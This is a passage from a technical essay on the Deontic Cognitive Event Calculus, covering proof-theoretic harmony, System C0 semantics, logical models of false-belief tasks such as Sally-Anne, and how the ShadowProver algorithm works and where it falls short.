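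Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that new rules must be conservative, meaning they must not make anything provable in the old vocabulary that was not provable before. Dummett's remedy was harmony, a match between the grounds for asserting a formula and the consequences of asserting it. The detour test for "and" is one way to check harmony, and tonk fails it. In a proof that goes from P to P tonk Q to Q, the detour cannot be removed, because the proof contains no separate proof of Q.

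Some of DCEC's rules pass this test. Suppose a proof uses R_K to infer that an agent knows φ from a set Γ of things it knows, and then uses R4 to infer that φ is true. We can reach the same conclusion without R_K by applying R4 to each member of Γ and then following the proof of φ from Γ. Applying R4 to knowledge obtained by reasoning therefore proves nothing that was not already provable.

R13 fails even with its timing corrected. Together with R1 and R4, it lets us derive an event in the world from an intention, and there is no more direct derivation. We could not derive the event from the intention without R13, so the rule also fails Belnap's condition. R13 has the same kind of fault as tonk, but it is much weaker because it lets us prove only that agents do what they intend.

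Desire has a different problem, because D appears in none of the schemata in the 2017 list. If an operator's rules fix its meaning, D has no meaning beyond what the grammar gives it. Every proof would still work if D were renamed "fears." Obligation has almost the same problem, because R14 has an obligation as a premise but no schema lets us derive one.

The 2017 paper contains no proof of harmony, but a short argument shows that the rules are at least consistent once R10 and R13 are corrected. If we erase the mental operators from any DCEC proof, so that K(a, t, φ), B(a, t, φ) and the others become simply φ, and replace O(a, t, φ, χ) with φ → χ, every schema becomes a step that first-order logic already allows. For example, R1 becomes φ → φ, and R14 becomes modus ponens. So a proof of a contradiction from no premises would become a first-order proof of a contradiction, and no such proof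 exists. Tonk and the misprinted R10 both fail this test.

The argument covers only the rules, so a robot's premises can still conflict, as they do when the robot has two incompatible duties. Erasure also treats believing something as the same as its being true, so it cannot serve as an account of belief.

### System C0

In the Delhi talk, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord try to give a real semantics for a small part of the calculus. They wanted a program that merges conflicting beliefs from several agents, so they needed to know when a set of beliefs can hold together. Their System C0 has simple sentences, "not", "or" and an operator B(a, φ) for belief, but no quantifiers or times.

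A structure S in this system has two parts. One is a set Γ of formulas without belief operators. The other is a function β that assigns a further structure to each agent. They give four clauses:

- If φ has no belief operators, S satisfies φ when φ is provable from Γ.
- S satisfies B(a, φ) when the structure β(a) satisfies φ.
- S satisfies ¬φ when it does not satisfy φ.
- S satisfies φ ∨ ψ when it satisfies φ or satisfies ψ.

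Suppose the outer structure contains only "there is no fire", and the nurse's structure contains "the alarm is sounding" and "either the alarm is not sounding or there is a fire". From the nurse's two statements one can prove that there is a fire, so the nurse believes there is a fire although there is none. The nurse's structure also assigns a structure to the robot, which gives what the nurse believes the robot believes.

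For beliefs about plain facts, these clauses give exactly the same results as possible-worlds semantics. A propositional formula is provable from a set of premises just when it is true under every assignment of truth values that makes the premises true. When the premises are the nurse's beliefs, those assignments are the worlds compatible with them. The nurse in System C0 is therefore as logically omniscient as any agent in a Kripke model, so it is hard to see how she is more cognitively realistic than one.

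The clauses also conflict. If neither p nor ¬p is provable from Γ, the first clause implies that S does not satisfy ¬p, and the third implies that it does. The natural repair is to use the last two clauses only for formulas that contain B, but then, unlike with the ordinary "or", moving the brackets can change whether S satisfies a formula. Let Γ contain only p ∨ q, and let agent a have no beliefs about r. Then S satisfies (p ∨ q) ∨ B(a, r), because p ∨ q is provable. It does not satisfy p ∨ (q ∨ B(a, r)), because neither p nor q is provable alone.

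This affects the main result of the talk, a lemma that a structure satisfying both premises of a resolution step also satisfies the conclusion. Resolution derives "A or B" from "A or χ" and "B or not χ". The proof assumes that a structure satisfying a disjunction always satisfies one of its parts, but that assumption fails when Γ contains only p ∨ q. The slides state a second lemma for resolution inside an agent's beliefs and omit its proof as similar. The argument on the slides is incomplete, though it can probably be fixed with more careful clauses.

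For intentions, they suggest a second function like β, independent of beliefs. They take knowledge to be justified true belief, and they also require that whatever an agent knows be derivable in the outer structure. This ensures that what an agent knows is true, but it does not represent the agent's reasons, even though they had objected to possible worlds partly for leaving reasons out.

Obligation was the hardest, because it has both a condition and a content. They offer a definition, which they label a solution "sort of":

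O(a, φ, ψ) ≡ [B(a, φ) → K(a, I(a, ψ))]

In words, a ought to do ψ given φ if and only if, if a believes φ, then a knows that it intends ψ. This turns R14, which leads from duties to intentions, into an equivalence, with bad results. An agent that believes the condition but does not intend to act has no duty, so nobody can neglect a duty. A burglar who believes that the house is empty and knows that he intends to rob it ought to rob it. If the robot does not believe that the alarm is sounding, the conditional is automatically true, so the robot has a duty to do everything if the alarm is sounding.

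### What the worlds were good for

Kripke models explain what the operators mean, and they can also show that a conclusion does not follow. For example, a model with three worlds can show that an agent may know the alarm is sounding without knowing that it knows this. Each world reaches itself. World 1 also reaches world 2, and world 2 also reaches world 3, but world 1 does not reach world 3. The alarm sounds in worlds 1 and 2 but not in world 3. At world 1 the agent knows that the alarm is sounding, because it sounds in both worlds that world 1 reaches. At world 2 the agent does not know this, because world 2 reaches world 3. Since world 1 reaches world 2, the agent at world 1 does not know that it knows. This countermodel shows that no logic whose rules hold in the model can derive "the agent knows that it knows" from "the agent knows".

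For some logics, a program can build countermodels. *Local Intuitionistic Modal Logics and Their Calculi* (2024) presents a search procedure that always stops with either a proof or a finite countermodel. DCEC contains first-order logic, so no procedure could do this for all its formulas, but its designers offer no countermodels even in simple cases. No schema in the 2017 list seems to lead from K(r, 1, φ) to K(r, 1, K(r, 1, φ)). Confirming that the step can't be derived would require reasoning about every possible proof, or finding a model in which all the schemata hold and the step fails. One can use such a model as a tool without accepting it as an account of what knowledge is, just as the erasure argument uses a reading of belief that nobody accepts. So rejecting possible worlds as a theory of meaning is no reason to do without countermodels.

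Models also provide a standard for judging a set of rules. A proof system is sound if everything provable is true in every model, and complete if everything true in every model is provable. Some of DCEC's designers hold that it makes no sense to ask whether a cognitive calculus is sound or complete, because it has no models. Yet the Delhi talk lists soundness and completeness theorems for more operators as future work, which makes sense only if System C0 or something like it counts as a standard.

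Eckhardt and Pym give a semantics based on inference and prove soundness and completeness for four standard modal logics, K, KT, K4 and S4. They start with a base, a set of rules about simple sentences, such as "from p and q, infer r". A simple sentence holds at a base if it can be derived from the rules. The formula φ → ψ holds at a base if ψ holds at every extension of the base at which φ holds. For the modal operator □, which can stand for "it is known that", they add a relation between bases. □φ holds at a base if φ holds at every base that the relation reaches from it.

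Their method is not complete for logics with an axiom that, when applied to knowledge, means that agents who do not know something know that they do not know it. The best-known of these logics is S5, a common choice for idealized knowledge, which *Base-extension Semantics for S5 Modal Logic* (2024) takes up. The relation between bases also closely resembles Kripke's relation between worlds. Eckhardt and Pym defend this as legitimate, but someone who objects to possible worlds as unrealistic might object to it too. The four logics also have no quantifiers, no times and only one modal operator, so extending the result to DCEC would take a lot of work.

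Without a theory of meaning, we can still ask whether a prover accepts only what the inference schemata allow, and whether it eventually finds every proof they allow. Govindarajulu and colleagues list this narrower question as future work too, even for the small calculus of belief, obligation and goals for which they designed their algorithm. For a robot that acts only on proofs, it is more urgent than the question of meaning, because what the robot does depends on the prover's output.

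## How does the calculus model what other people wrongly believe?

A robot that works among people sometimes has to predict what they will do because of a false belief. If a colleague has moved a patient's insulin from the cupboard to the refrigerator, a nurse who doesn't know this will go to the cupboard. A robot that tracks only the insulin's location can't predict that. The family of logics that includes DCEC began with a model of this kind of reasoning, for which psychologists have a standard test.

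### Sally, Anne and the marble

In the best-known version of the false-belief task, a child watches a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble, and the right answer is the basket.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced tests of this kind in 1983. Most children over four pass, while younger children usually name the box, where they know the marble is. Braüner cites a meta-analysis of 178 studies with more than 4,000 children, in which the pattern held across countries and many versions of the task. Autistic children tend to pass later. However, in *How to Pass the False-Belief Task Before Your Fourth Birthday*, Rubio-Fernández and Geurts (2013) got three-year-olds to pass a streamlined version that made it easier to keep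 following Sally's point of view.

Logicians ask something else about the task, namely which principles are enough to derive "the basket" from the story.

### A belief that outlasts the fact

Arkoudas and Bringsjord gave their answer in *Toward formalizing common-sense psychology* (2008). In their model, seeing something brings knowledge of it, and knowledge brings belief, as in the later DCEC. They add an axiom about how beliefs persist:

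C ∀a ∀f ∀t ∀u [B(a, holds(f, t)) ∧ B(a, t < u) ∧ ¬B(a, clipped(t, f, u)) → B(a, holds(f, u))]

If an agent believes that a condition held earlier, and doesn't believe that anything has ended it since, the agent believes that it still holds. In the event calculus, a condition continues to hold only if nothing has ended it. The axiom for beliefs drops this requirement, so an agent can keep believing that a condition holds after it has ended.

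Suppose Sally sees the marble in the basket at moment 1, Anne moves it at moment 3, and Sally is back at moment 5. The answer then follows in a few lines:

1. P(sally, holds(inBasket, 1)). Premise: Sally sees the marble in the basket.
2. B(sally, holds(inBasket, 1)). From line 1, by way of knowledge.
3. B(sally, 1 < 5). Premise: Sally believes that moment 1 came before moment 5.
4. ¬B(sally, clipped(1, inBasket, 5)). Premise: Sally doesn't believe that anyone has moved the marble.
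5. B(sally, holds(inBasket, 5)). From lines 2 to 4, by the persistence axiom.

The axiom is common knowledge, so the child who answers the question knows it and can apply it to Sally. The proof does not use the child's own knowledge that the marble is in the box.

Most of the difficulty is in line 4. It states that Sally lacks a belief, and none of the schemata in DCEC's 2017 list has a conclusion of that form. The modeller has to supply the line directly or derive it from a further principle, for example that Sally could learn of the move only by seeing it. That assumption is safe in a story with two dolls but could fail in a hospital, where a colleague might phone with the news.

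The axiom also doesn't include the time at which someone holds a belief. If Sally opens the empty basket at moment 6 and realizes that someone moved the marble, line 4 becomes false, but the notation can't express that it was true earlier. The later calculi can express this because they attach a time to every belief.

Arkoudas and Bringsjord ran the reasoning in an interactive theorem prover, where a person guides the proof and the program checks it. The group also built a public demonstration, which Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Bringing Second Life To Life* (2008) describes. It featured "Eddie", a character in the online virtual world Second Life with the mind of a four-year-old. Software translated conversational English into logic, passed it to a theorem prover, and moved Eddie by simulating keystrokes. In the first run, Eddie wrongly predicted that a person whose teddy bear had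 been moved would look in its new place. The researchers then changed Eddie's reasoning, and he answered correctly in the second run.

The demonstration showed that one system could produce both the typical wrong answer and the right one. It is weak evidence about how children move from the wrong answer to the right one, since Eddie changed instantly. Bringsjord said at the time that the aim was to build more interesting artificial characters, not to predict human behaviour. He also told techpartner.news, in *Child like intelligence created in Second Life*, that reasoning by formal logic isn't automatically fast and that a growing store of knowledge made it harder.

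### Tasks of any depth

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu extended the model in 2019 to cover beliefs about beliefs, using a hierarchy of tasks in which each level adds one more secret observation to the story. This table gives their characteristic formula for each of the first three levels. Anne moves the object, Sally leaves, and In(basket) means that the object is in its original place.

| Level | What happens | Formula |
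|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anne moves the object while Sally is away. | B_Anne B_Sally In(basket) |
| 2 | Sally secretly watches Anne move it. | B_Sally B_Anne B_Sally In(basket) |
| 3 | Anne secretly sees Sally watching. | B_Anne B_Sally B_Anne B_Sally In(basket) |

At level 2, Sally knows where the object is and knows that Anne thinks Sally has been fooled. At level 3, Anne knows that Sally wasn't fooled, but Sally doesn't know that Anne knows. Each further level adds one more operator. The formula for a subject who watches the scene has another operator at the front, for what the subject believes about Anne and Sally.

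The formulas don't separate the levels, however. In the simple level-1 story, Sally believes that the object is in the basket, and she has no reason to doubt that Anne believes it too, or that Anne takes Sally to believe it, so the level-2 formula is already true. Anne knows that Sally noticed nothing and can work this out, so the level-3 formula is true as well. The second level is harder because Sally no longer believes that the object is in the basket, a fact that the level-2 formula leaves out. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu mention that the other formulas need adjusting from level to level, but they don't print the adjusted versions. Their list for level 1 also contains a slip, since one line has the agent who moved the object believing afterwards that it is still in the first box.

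They then define an infinitary task, which covers all the finite levels. An ordinary proof uses finitely many premises, so it can't draw a conclusion from infinitely many results, one for each level. Logicians have studied a stronger rule that infers "for all n, φ(n)" from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. A machine can't process infinitely many proofs, but it can use a finite recipe that yields the proof for any given n. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu use a computable version of the rule based on this idea, and the theorem prover ShadowProver carries out the reasoning.

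The formalization also uses the common-knowledge operator C, because a single formula with C implies statements about knowledge at every depth. Common knowledge is always true, so C can't apply to the false statement that the object is still in the basket. It can apply to the persistence axiom and to true background, such as the fact that both agents saw the object go into the basket at moment 1. Each extra level would still need its own version of line 4, nested under more operators. The two-page report doesn't explain how ShadowProver obtains those premises, which is the most interesting part of the problem, and it includes no proofs or running times.

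The report also answers the objection that people have trouble even with third-order beliefs. The researchers reply that many of their college-level subjects can easily prove the right answer at any level, but they give no numbers. Proving an answer with time to think is also a different skill from keeping track of a real situation as it unfolds.

The 2019 report presents this as the first simulation in formal logic beyond level 2. A comparison table in Bolander's 2016 Helsinki talk, *Seeing is Believing*, complicates that claim. It lists the 2008 avatar as limited to beliefs about plain facts, but two other systems as having unlimited depth. One runs on ACT-R, a general computer model of human cognition, and the other is Braüner's logic. Neither was built for tasks with quantifiers, such as representing Sally's belief about how many objects are in a box that holds several. The claim is more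 plausible if it is limited to such tasks.

### Taking Sally's place

Braüner objects that Arkoudas and Bringsjord describe the implementation of their 2008 model but don't print a complete formal proof. Braüner also objects that their rules leave out what seems to be the central step, in which the child stops thinking from its own point of view and reasons as if it were Sally.

Braüner formalizes that step in hybrid logic, which extends modal logic with names for points of view. If s names Sally's point of view, then @s φ means that φ is true from Sally's point of view, whatever the reasoner's own. One rule lets a reasoner adopt the viewpoint s, draw conclusions there, and bring a result back. The reasoner may carry only statements that begin with @ in or out, because their truth doesn't depend on who considers them.

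In his proof, Sally leaves at time 0, Anne moves the marble at time 1, and the child answers at time 2. The premises are that Sally saw the marble in the basket at time 0, saw that nobody moved it then, and didn't see anyone move it at time 1. The child now reasons as Sally:

1. I saw the marble in the basket at time 0, so I believe it was there.
2. I saw that nobody moved it at time 0, so I believe that nobody did.
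3. My beliefs are consistent, so I don't believe that somebody moved it then.
4. A belief about the marble's place persists unless I believe that somebody moved it, so I believe it was in the basket at time 1.
5. I didn't see anyone move it at time 1, and seeing is the only way I could have come to believe it, so I don't believe that anyone did.
6. By persistence again, I believe that it is in the basket at time 2.

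The child then returns to its own viewpoint and concludes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. Steps 3 and 5 derive the beliefs that the shorter proof had to assume in line 4, but step 5 relies on a principle that Braüner says depends on the scenario.

Braüner's proof needs no quantifiers, because the story has only three relevant times. Its persistence principle is also narrow, covering only the marble's location and the act of moving it. If heat could make the marble evaporate, he would have to rewrite the principle, whereas the 2008 axiom covers any event that ends any condition.

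The criticism about perspective applies less to the later DCEC. Its rule R_B allows inferences from an agent's beliefs alone, which is quite close to taking the agent's perspective and then returning to one's own. But R_B makes agents logically omniscient, which Braüner's belief operator avoids.

In *Incorrect Responses in First-Order False-Belief Tests*, Braüner (2020) also uses his logic to account for the children who fail. He proposes that they reason from their own viewpoint instead of Sally's, and shows that the answer "in the box" then follows by logically correct rules. On this account, young children reason well but answer a different question from the one the experimenter meant. The proofs show that this explanation is coherent, but experiments are needed to test whether it is true of children.

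### Worlds that multiply

A third way to handle the false-belief task uses possible worlds, which DCEC's designers reject. In dynamic epistemic logic, a Kripke model represents what everyone believes at a given moment, and each action transforms the model into a new one. *Seeing is Believing* (Bolander, 2014) applies this method to the Sally-Anne story.

Before Anne acts, the model has a single world, in which the marble is in the basket. After she acts, it has two. In world 1, the actual one, the marble is in the box, and in world 2 it is still in the basket. At world 1, Anne considers only world 1 possible and Sally considers only world 2 possible. At world 2, both consider only world 2 possible. Sally's arrow leads from world 1 to world 2, so she believes the marble is in the basket. All three 2019 formulas hold in the simple story, because in each one Sally's first arrow takes us from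 world 1 to world 2, and no later arrow leads out of it.

Bolander found a flaw in this first version. The action of moving the marble had Sally's ignorance built into it, so she acquired the false belief even if she never left the room. His repair makes the arrows depend on whether Sally can see Anne at that moment. The same description of "Anne moves the marble" then works in every story, and the modeller no longer has to decide by hand who will be deceived.

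Dissing and Bolander, in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2020), put the repaired version on Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two cameras on tripods beside it. People moved coloured cubes among three lidded boxes and walked in and out. After each action, the program made an updated copy of its model and an unchanged copy. It linked the people who saw the action to the updated copy and those who missed it to the unchanged one. The robot then answered spoken questions by following these links.

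Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot took part in 25 trials, and the robot identified the false beliefs correctly in all of them. In most trials somebody had to repeat an action that the cameras had missed, usually because a cube moved too fast. So the trials are good evidence for the reasoning but not for the perception, because a robot in a real ward can't ask people to repeat actions it missed.

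The robot also passed a harder test, in which A and B each see the cube end up in box 2 but each wrongly thinks that the other believes it is in box 1. Dissing and Bolander designed this test on paper and acted it out in front of the robot without programming the robot for it.

The program assumes that everyone notices when somebody starts or stops watching, which rules out the secret observers on whom the 2019 hierarchy depends, although Bolander's logic can represent them. The robot also can't have false beliefs of its own, and its logic gives people no way to correct theirs. Later work addresses such changes of mind. For instance, *Towards epistemic-doxastic planning with observation and revision* spells out its assumptions about how knowledge and belief persist, and uses a second-order false-belief task as an example.

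The robot's method has a practical advantage over DCEC because its models are finite. The program can always establish that Sally does not believe something, while a search for a proof in DCEC may never end. DCEC has the richer language, with quantifiers, times and obligations. It can state, without listing who is in a room, that nobody there believes the room is empty.

### A room that notices who left

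In *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems*, Matthew Peveler and colleagues at Rensselaer and IBM apply DCEC to a meeting room that listens through microphones and displays information on the walls. To test it, they defined the "cognitive polysolid framework". It adds people who have beliefs about the blocks and about one another to the blocks world, an old test domain in which a program plans how to stack blocks on a table.

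One example has three blocks and two people. The first person puts block A on block B. The second sets the goal of having C on B and leaves. The first person then moves A back to the table. ShadowProver derives that the room and the first person believe A is on the table, while the second person believes it is still on B, just as Sally wrongly believes her marble is where she left it.

The first person then replaces the goal with a new one, A on C, and carries it out. The second person returns and tries to move A to the table. The room then shows the current goal, and the plan for reaching it, beside the goal that the second person still believes is current. This takes about 748 milliseconds on average, including network delays and several calls to ShadowProver and a planning program called Spectra. Peveler and colleagues write that the approach scales to more blocks, but they give figures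 only for this scenario.

They also try to prove a general property of such rooms, which they call "expectation of usefulness". If you see something happen and see that a colleague is not there, you will believe that the room is going to tell your colleague. They derive this from the assumptions that the room perceives everything that happens in it, that people perceive only what is near them, and that it is common knowledge that the room tells people whatever it believes they have missed.

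The published proof sketch has a gap. One step establishes that the room believes the absent colleague did not *perceive* the event, but the next uses a formula in which the room believes the colleague does not *believe* it happened. No assumption connects the two, and the colleague may have learned of the event from a text message. Braüner's proof uses the principle that seeing is the only source of the belief. Adding this principle fixes the proof, but the room will then repeat news to people who have already heard it elsewhere.

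Taken literally, the assumptions also oblige the room to tell people every fact it believes they have missed, even facts that don't matter to them. By contrast, if you tell Dissing and Bolander's robot which cube you have come for, it speaks up only if you are wrong about where that cube is.

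## How does ShadowProver find a proof?

Researchers have spent decades improving programs that search for proofs in first-order logic, so it makes sense to reuse one instead of writing a prover for DCEC from scratch. But a first-order prover has no rules for knowledge, belief or duty. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe two straightforward ways around this and reject both.

### Shortcuts that fail

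Declaring K to be an ordinary relation between agents and facts lets the prover run at full speed, but the prover can then derive the contradiction in the knife example.

Alternatively, one can write out the whole proof system as first-order axioms. Formulas become objects that the axioms describe, so "if P then Q" turns into a term imp(p, q), and a relation such as Provable applies to these terms. Modus ponens becomes

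∀x ∀y (Provable(x) ∧ Provable(imp(x, y)) → Provable(y))

The other rules become axioms of the same kind. The knife example causes no problem, because the statement that Moe is the owner of the knife is now a term, eq(moe, owner(knife)), which doesn't trigger the prover's built-in rule for swapping equals. This encoding is accurate, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it "excruciatingly slow". First-order provers get much of their speed from special methods for "and", "or" and "not", but those methods don't work here because the connectives are inside terms. The prover has to search through the axioms for every trivial step.

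Logicians often use another route, the Standard Translation, which turns "the nurse believes φ" into "φ is true at every world linked to this one", a first-order sentence about worlds. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019) object in *Learning Ex Nihilo* that such schemes are semantic and apply only to propositional logics. The first objection is the real obstacle, because DCEC has no worlds to translate into, but the second is wrong, because the translation extends to logics with quantifiers.

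### Shadows

ShadowProver hides the modal formulas from the first-order prover. Its basic operation, atomizing, replaces a formula with a propositional atom, a symbol that stands for a whole sentence and has no parts. Each formula has its own atom, which never changes.

Govindarajulu and colleagues sort formulas into three levels:

- Level 0: purely propositional formulas, such as Rainy.
- Level 1: formulas with first-order relations or quantifiers, such as Sleepy(jack).
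- Level 2: formulas with modal operators, such as K(a, t, Sleepy(jack)).

Shadowing a formula to a given level means replacing each part above that level with its atom. For example, the level 1 shadow of Rainy ∧ Sleepy(jack) ∧ K(a, t, Sleepy(jack)) is Rainy ∧ Sleepy(jack) ∧ s, where s is the atom for the knowledge formula. At level 0, Sleepy(jack) also becomes an atom, leaving only atoms and connectives. ShadowProver uses level 1 because a first-order prover can handle everything up to that level.

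The published definition replaces every subformula above the chosen level, and a formula counts as a subformula of itself. Taken literally, the definition turns the whole example above into a single atom, because the example contains a modal operator. That would severely weaken the method. In the proof about the ward alarm, P(r, 1, φ) → K(r, 1, φ) has to keep its arrow so that the prover can derive k from p and p → k. RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver*, a short page about the program, gives a workable version that replaces only the "atomic modal formulae", those that begin with an operator.

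### The loop

Given a set of premises and a goal, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Shadow the premises and the goal to level 1.
2. Pass the shadows to a first-order prover. If it finds a proof, return the proof and stop.
3. If it fails, go back to the original premises and add whatever the modal inference schemata yield from them.
4. Reason forward inside each modal context, for example from everything that one agent believes, and add the results. This step calls the algorithm itself, so it can deal with beliefs about beliefs.
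5. If steps 3 and 4 have added nothing, report failure. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the larger set of premises.

In the knife case, the detective a knows that the owner of the knife is the killer and doesn't know that Moe is, and Moe does own the knife. Shadowing turns these premises into

- s1
- ¬s2
- Moe = owner(knife)

The prover may still swap "Moe" and "owner(knife)" wherever it finds them, but s1 and s2 have no parts to swap, so it can't derive s2 from s1 and the contradiction disappears.

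Step 3 uses R4, the rule that whatever an agent knows is true, to add Killer(owner(knife)). Shadowing leaves this formula unchanged because it is plain first-order, so the prover may now replace owner(knife) with Moe and conclude that Moe is the killer. This conclusion is correct, and it is about Moe, not about what the detective knows.

Suppose the detective then learns that Moe owns the knife, which adds K(a, Moe = owner(knife)). At step 4, the algorithm takes what the detective knows as the premises of a separate problem. The swap is legitimate there because the detective knows both facts. The result, K(a, Killer(Moe)), goes back to the outer problem, where its atom is s2. The premises now contain both s2 and ¬s2. This contradiction is correct, because a detective who knows both facts and reasons as perfectly as DCEC's agents do must also know that Moe is the killer.

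Govindarajulu and colleagues print a smaller example as input to their program. The premises are that John believes he is happy and that John believes he is smiling, and the goal is that John believes he is happy and smiling. All three formulas are modal, so their shadows are three unrelated atoms, s1, s2 and s3, and the first-order prover can't derive s3 from s1 and s2. Step 4 takes the two non-modal propositions John believes, "happy" and "smiling", and the prover derives "happy and smiling" from them. The algorithm then adds John's belief that he is happy and smiling to the premises. The shadow of that belief is s3, so on the second pass the goal is one of the prover's premises.

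All the reasoning in this example is modal, and modal reasoning takes time. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu ran a generalized form of the program, ShadowReasoner, on a story about Robert, a guest at a dinner in a grand house. The program took about 0.1 milliseconds to work out that Robert's drink is an aperitif, which needs only first-order logic. It took about 0.9 seconds, about 9,000 times as long, to derive three nested beliefs, the deepest being that Robert believes his host believes that Robert believes the host is wealthy.

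ShadowReasoner splits the inference schemata of any calculus into those that a first-order prover can carry out on shadows and the rest. The rest may include schemata for analogy and other reasoning that doesn't guarantee its conclusions, and the loop stays the same.

### A calculus with three rules

Govindarajulu and colleagues present the algorithm for a small calculus instead of full DCEC. This calculus adds three operators to first-order logic: belief, B(a, t, φ); conditional obligation, O(a, t, φ, ψ); and G(a, t, ψ), which means that a has ψ as a goal at time t. There are finitely many agents, and the moments come in a fixed order. The calculus has no operators for perception or knowledge, and its agents can't have beliefs about themselves as themselves.

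It has three rules:

- I_R is resolution, which may first fill in variables so that a formula and its negation match. From "x is not a bed or x is clean" and "b4 is a bed" it infers "b4 is clean", by putting b4 for x.
- I_B does the same inside one agent's beliefs. If a nurse believes at moment 1 that bed 4 or bed 5 is free, and believes at moment 3 that bed 4 is not, then from moment 3 onwards the nurse believes that bed 5 is free.
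- I_O turns duties into goals. It resembles R14, but the agent need only believe that it has the duty.

The first-order prover handles I_R, while I_B and I_O supply the modal expansions. This small calculus is too weak for the example about John. I_B can combine two beliefs only if one contains a formula that the other negates. Neither "happy" nor "smiling" negates the other, so none of the three rules gives John a belief in both. A resolution prover avoids this problem by refutation, which means assuming that the goal is false and looking for a contradiction. The small calculus doesn't allow refutation, because it defines a proof as a chain of steps that ends in the goal. Full DCEC doesn't have this problem, because R_B lets an agent believe anything provable from its beliefs, by any method.

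The algorithm currently proves formulas that can't be proved in the calculus it is supposed to implement, though this mismatch is easy to repair.

### Wrong proofs and missed proofs

Govindarajulu released ShadowProver in 2017 as "A Fast and Exact Prover for Higher-order Modal Logic". But in 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues had not yet proved that its algorithm is sound (accepts only what the rules allow) or complete (eventually finds every proof the rules allow).

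Soundness is easy to argue for simple cases. Every formula that the loop adds to the premises comes from a modal schema or from reasoning inside an agent's beliefs, which R_B allows. If we take a first-order proof from the shadows and replace each atom that stands for a modal formula with that formula, every step remains valid, because no step could depend on what is inside the formula. The result is a DCEC proof, assuming that the first-order prover has no errors.

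The argument breaks down when a quantifier outside a modal formula reaches a variable inside it. Suppose there is somebody whom the detective believes to be the killer, and somebody whom he doesn't believe to be the killer:

- ∃x B(a, 1, Killer(x))
- ∃x ¬B(a, 1, Killer(x))

These are compatible, since x could be Moe in the first and the butler in the second. But the belief formula is the same in both lines, so the same atom s replaces it, and the shadows are ∃x s and ∃x ¬s. Since x does not occur in s, the quantifiers have no effect, and the prover is left with s and ¬s, from which it can derive anything. Replacing belief formulas with atoms was meant to prevent the contradiction in the knife case, but here it causes one.

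One remedy is to replace the entire quantified formula with an atom. This is safe, but the prover can then no longer apply "every robot knows that the alarm is sounding" to a particular robot, so the modal part of the system has to do that. Another remedy is to let the atom keep its variable, as in s(x). This makes the two premises compatible again, but the designer has to prevent the prover from exchanging "Moe" and "the owner of the knife" inside s. The published recipe uses a propositional atom, which has no place for a variable, so an implementer must depart from it somewhere. This problem matters for DCEC in particular because its designers say that a logic for ethics must have quantifiers.

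Completeness is harder to achieve. The algorithm assumes a first-order prover that reports failure whenever there is no proof, but no such prover can exist because first-order logic is only semi-decidable. On the first pass through a modal problem, there is usually no first-order proof, and a prover that keeps searching for one may prevent the loop from ever reaching step 3. The usual solution is to limit the time for each call and raise the limit each round. In full DCEC, the expansion may also never end, because R_B repeats each belief at every later moment. The algorithm then can't report failure at step 5, and it needs a schedule that eventually tries every possible step.

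The loop also misses some short proofs. Suppose that either the nurse or the robot knows that the alarm is sounding, but the modeller doesn't know which. In DCEC, one can prove by cases that the alarm is sounding, because R4 gives that conclusion whichever of them knows it. But the algorithm works only with the shadow k1 ∨ k2. R4 needs a premise that a particular agent knows something, and there is none here, so step 3 never produces the conclusion. A practical prover should add reasoning by cases, but the published steps don't include it.

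Bringsjord and Govindarajulu offer a theorem to justify the method. It states that if a collection of inference schemata is decidable (so that a program can always check whether a step follows one of them), then every inference made with those schemata has a corresponding inference in first-order logic. The proof relies on the fact that first-order logic can simulate any computer program, which explains why the slow encoding with the relation Provable is possible. The theorem doesn't show that alternating between shadows and modal rules will find the inference, or that every inference the loop accepts is legitimate. The paper with the small calculus cites *Learning Ex Nihilo* and still lists soundness and completeness as work to be done, so it evidently doesn't treat the theorem as settling the matter.

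This still appears to be true. In the README of its current code repository, the RAIR Lab repeats that shadowing achieves speed "without sacrificing consistency" but mentions no proof of either property. Anyone who wants a robot to act only on proofs should therefore use a separate, simple program to check each proof that ShadowProver returns. The checker would catch the error in the example of the detective's two suspects, but it would not help when ShadowProver misses a proof and the robot fails to act as a result.

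### What an ethical reasoner needs besides proofs

Govindarajulu and colleagues set three requirements for a program that reasons about ethics, in addition to those for the logic itself. It must have simple arithmetic and causation built in, because it has to compute the consequences of actions. It must be able to explain its reasoning in a way that people can understand and verify. And it must be able to find the most ethical action in a situation, as well as check whether a given action is ethical. They say the algorithm meets only some of their requirements.

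The arithmetic comes from SNARK, the first-order prover underneath ShadowProver, which has theories of numbers and lists and lets programmers attach their own procedures. SRI's *A Guide to SNARK* describes it as a prover that combines resolution with paramodulation, the rule for replacing equals with equals. Paramodulation is the step that goes wrong in the knife proof. Shadowing keeps the rule available but prevents SNARK from applying it to the formulas where it would cause this kind of error.

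Explaining a result is harder, because a resolution prover typically shows that denying a claim leads to a contradiction, which is a poor way to tell a nurse why the robot has turned off a pump. In the RAIR Lab's short description of the algorithm, the prover returns "true", while the 2019 version returns a proof. To turn that proof into an explanation, someone still has to restore the modal formulas and include the steps that expanded the premises.

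The lab has built ShadowProver into HyperSlate, a proof assistant in which a person lays out an argument as a diagram and asks an automated prover to confirm individual links. In the dinner-party diagrams, some boxes call a first-order reasoner and others call a reasoner for the cognitive calculus. The explanation is readable because a person designed it, so this approach is better suited to engineers checking a model in advance than to a robot that has to explain its actions on the ward.

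SNARK has been used to find answers outside ethics. It is the deductive core of NASA's Amphion, which assembles software from components to meet a user's specification, for example for calculations in planetary astronomy. So a search for a proof can also produce the thing whose existence it proves. But to show that an action is the *most* ethical, the program has to compare it with all the alternatives, and the published loop has no step for that.

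### The programs and their upkeep

The lab has several programs for DCEC and related calculi. Most of the available information about their condition comes from code repositories and project pages, few of which are dated.

- ShadowProver is the main prover. In 2017 it existed in both Java and Common Lisp. The lab's page about the program describes it as a Java program, while RAIR Lab's *Computational Reasoners*, a list of its software, still describes it as Lisp. There is also a light Python interface, which the current repository places on a separate branch.
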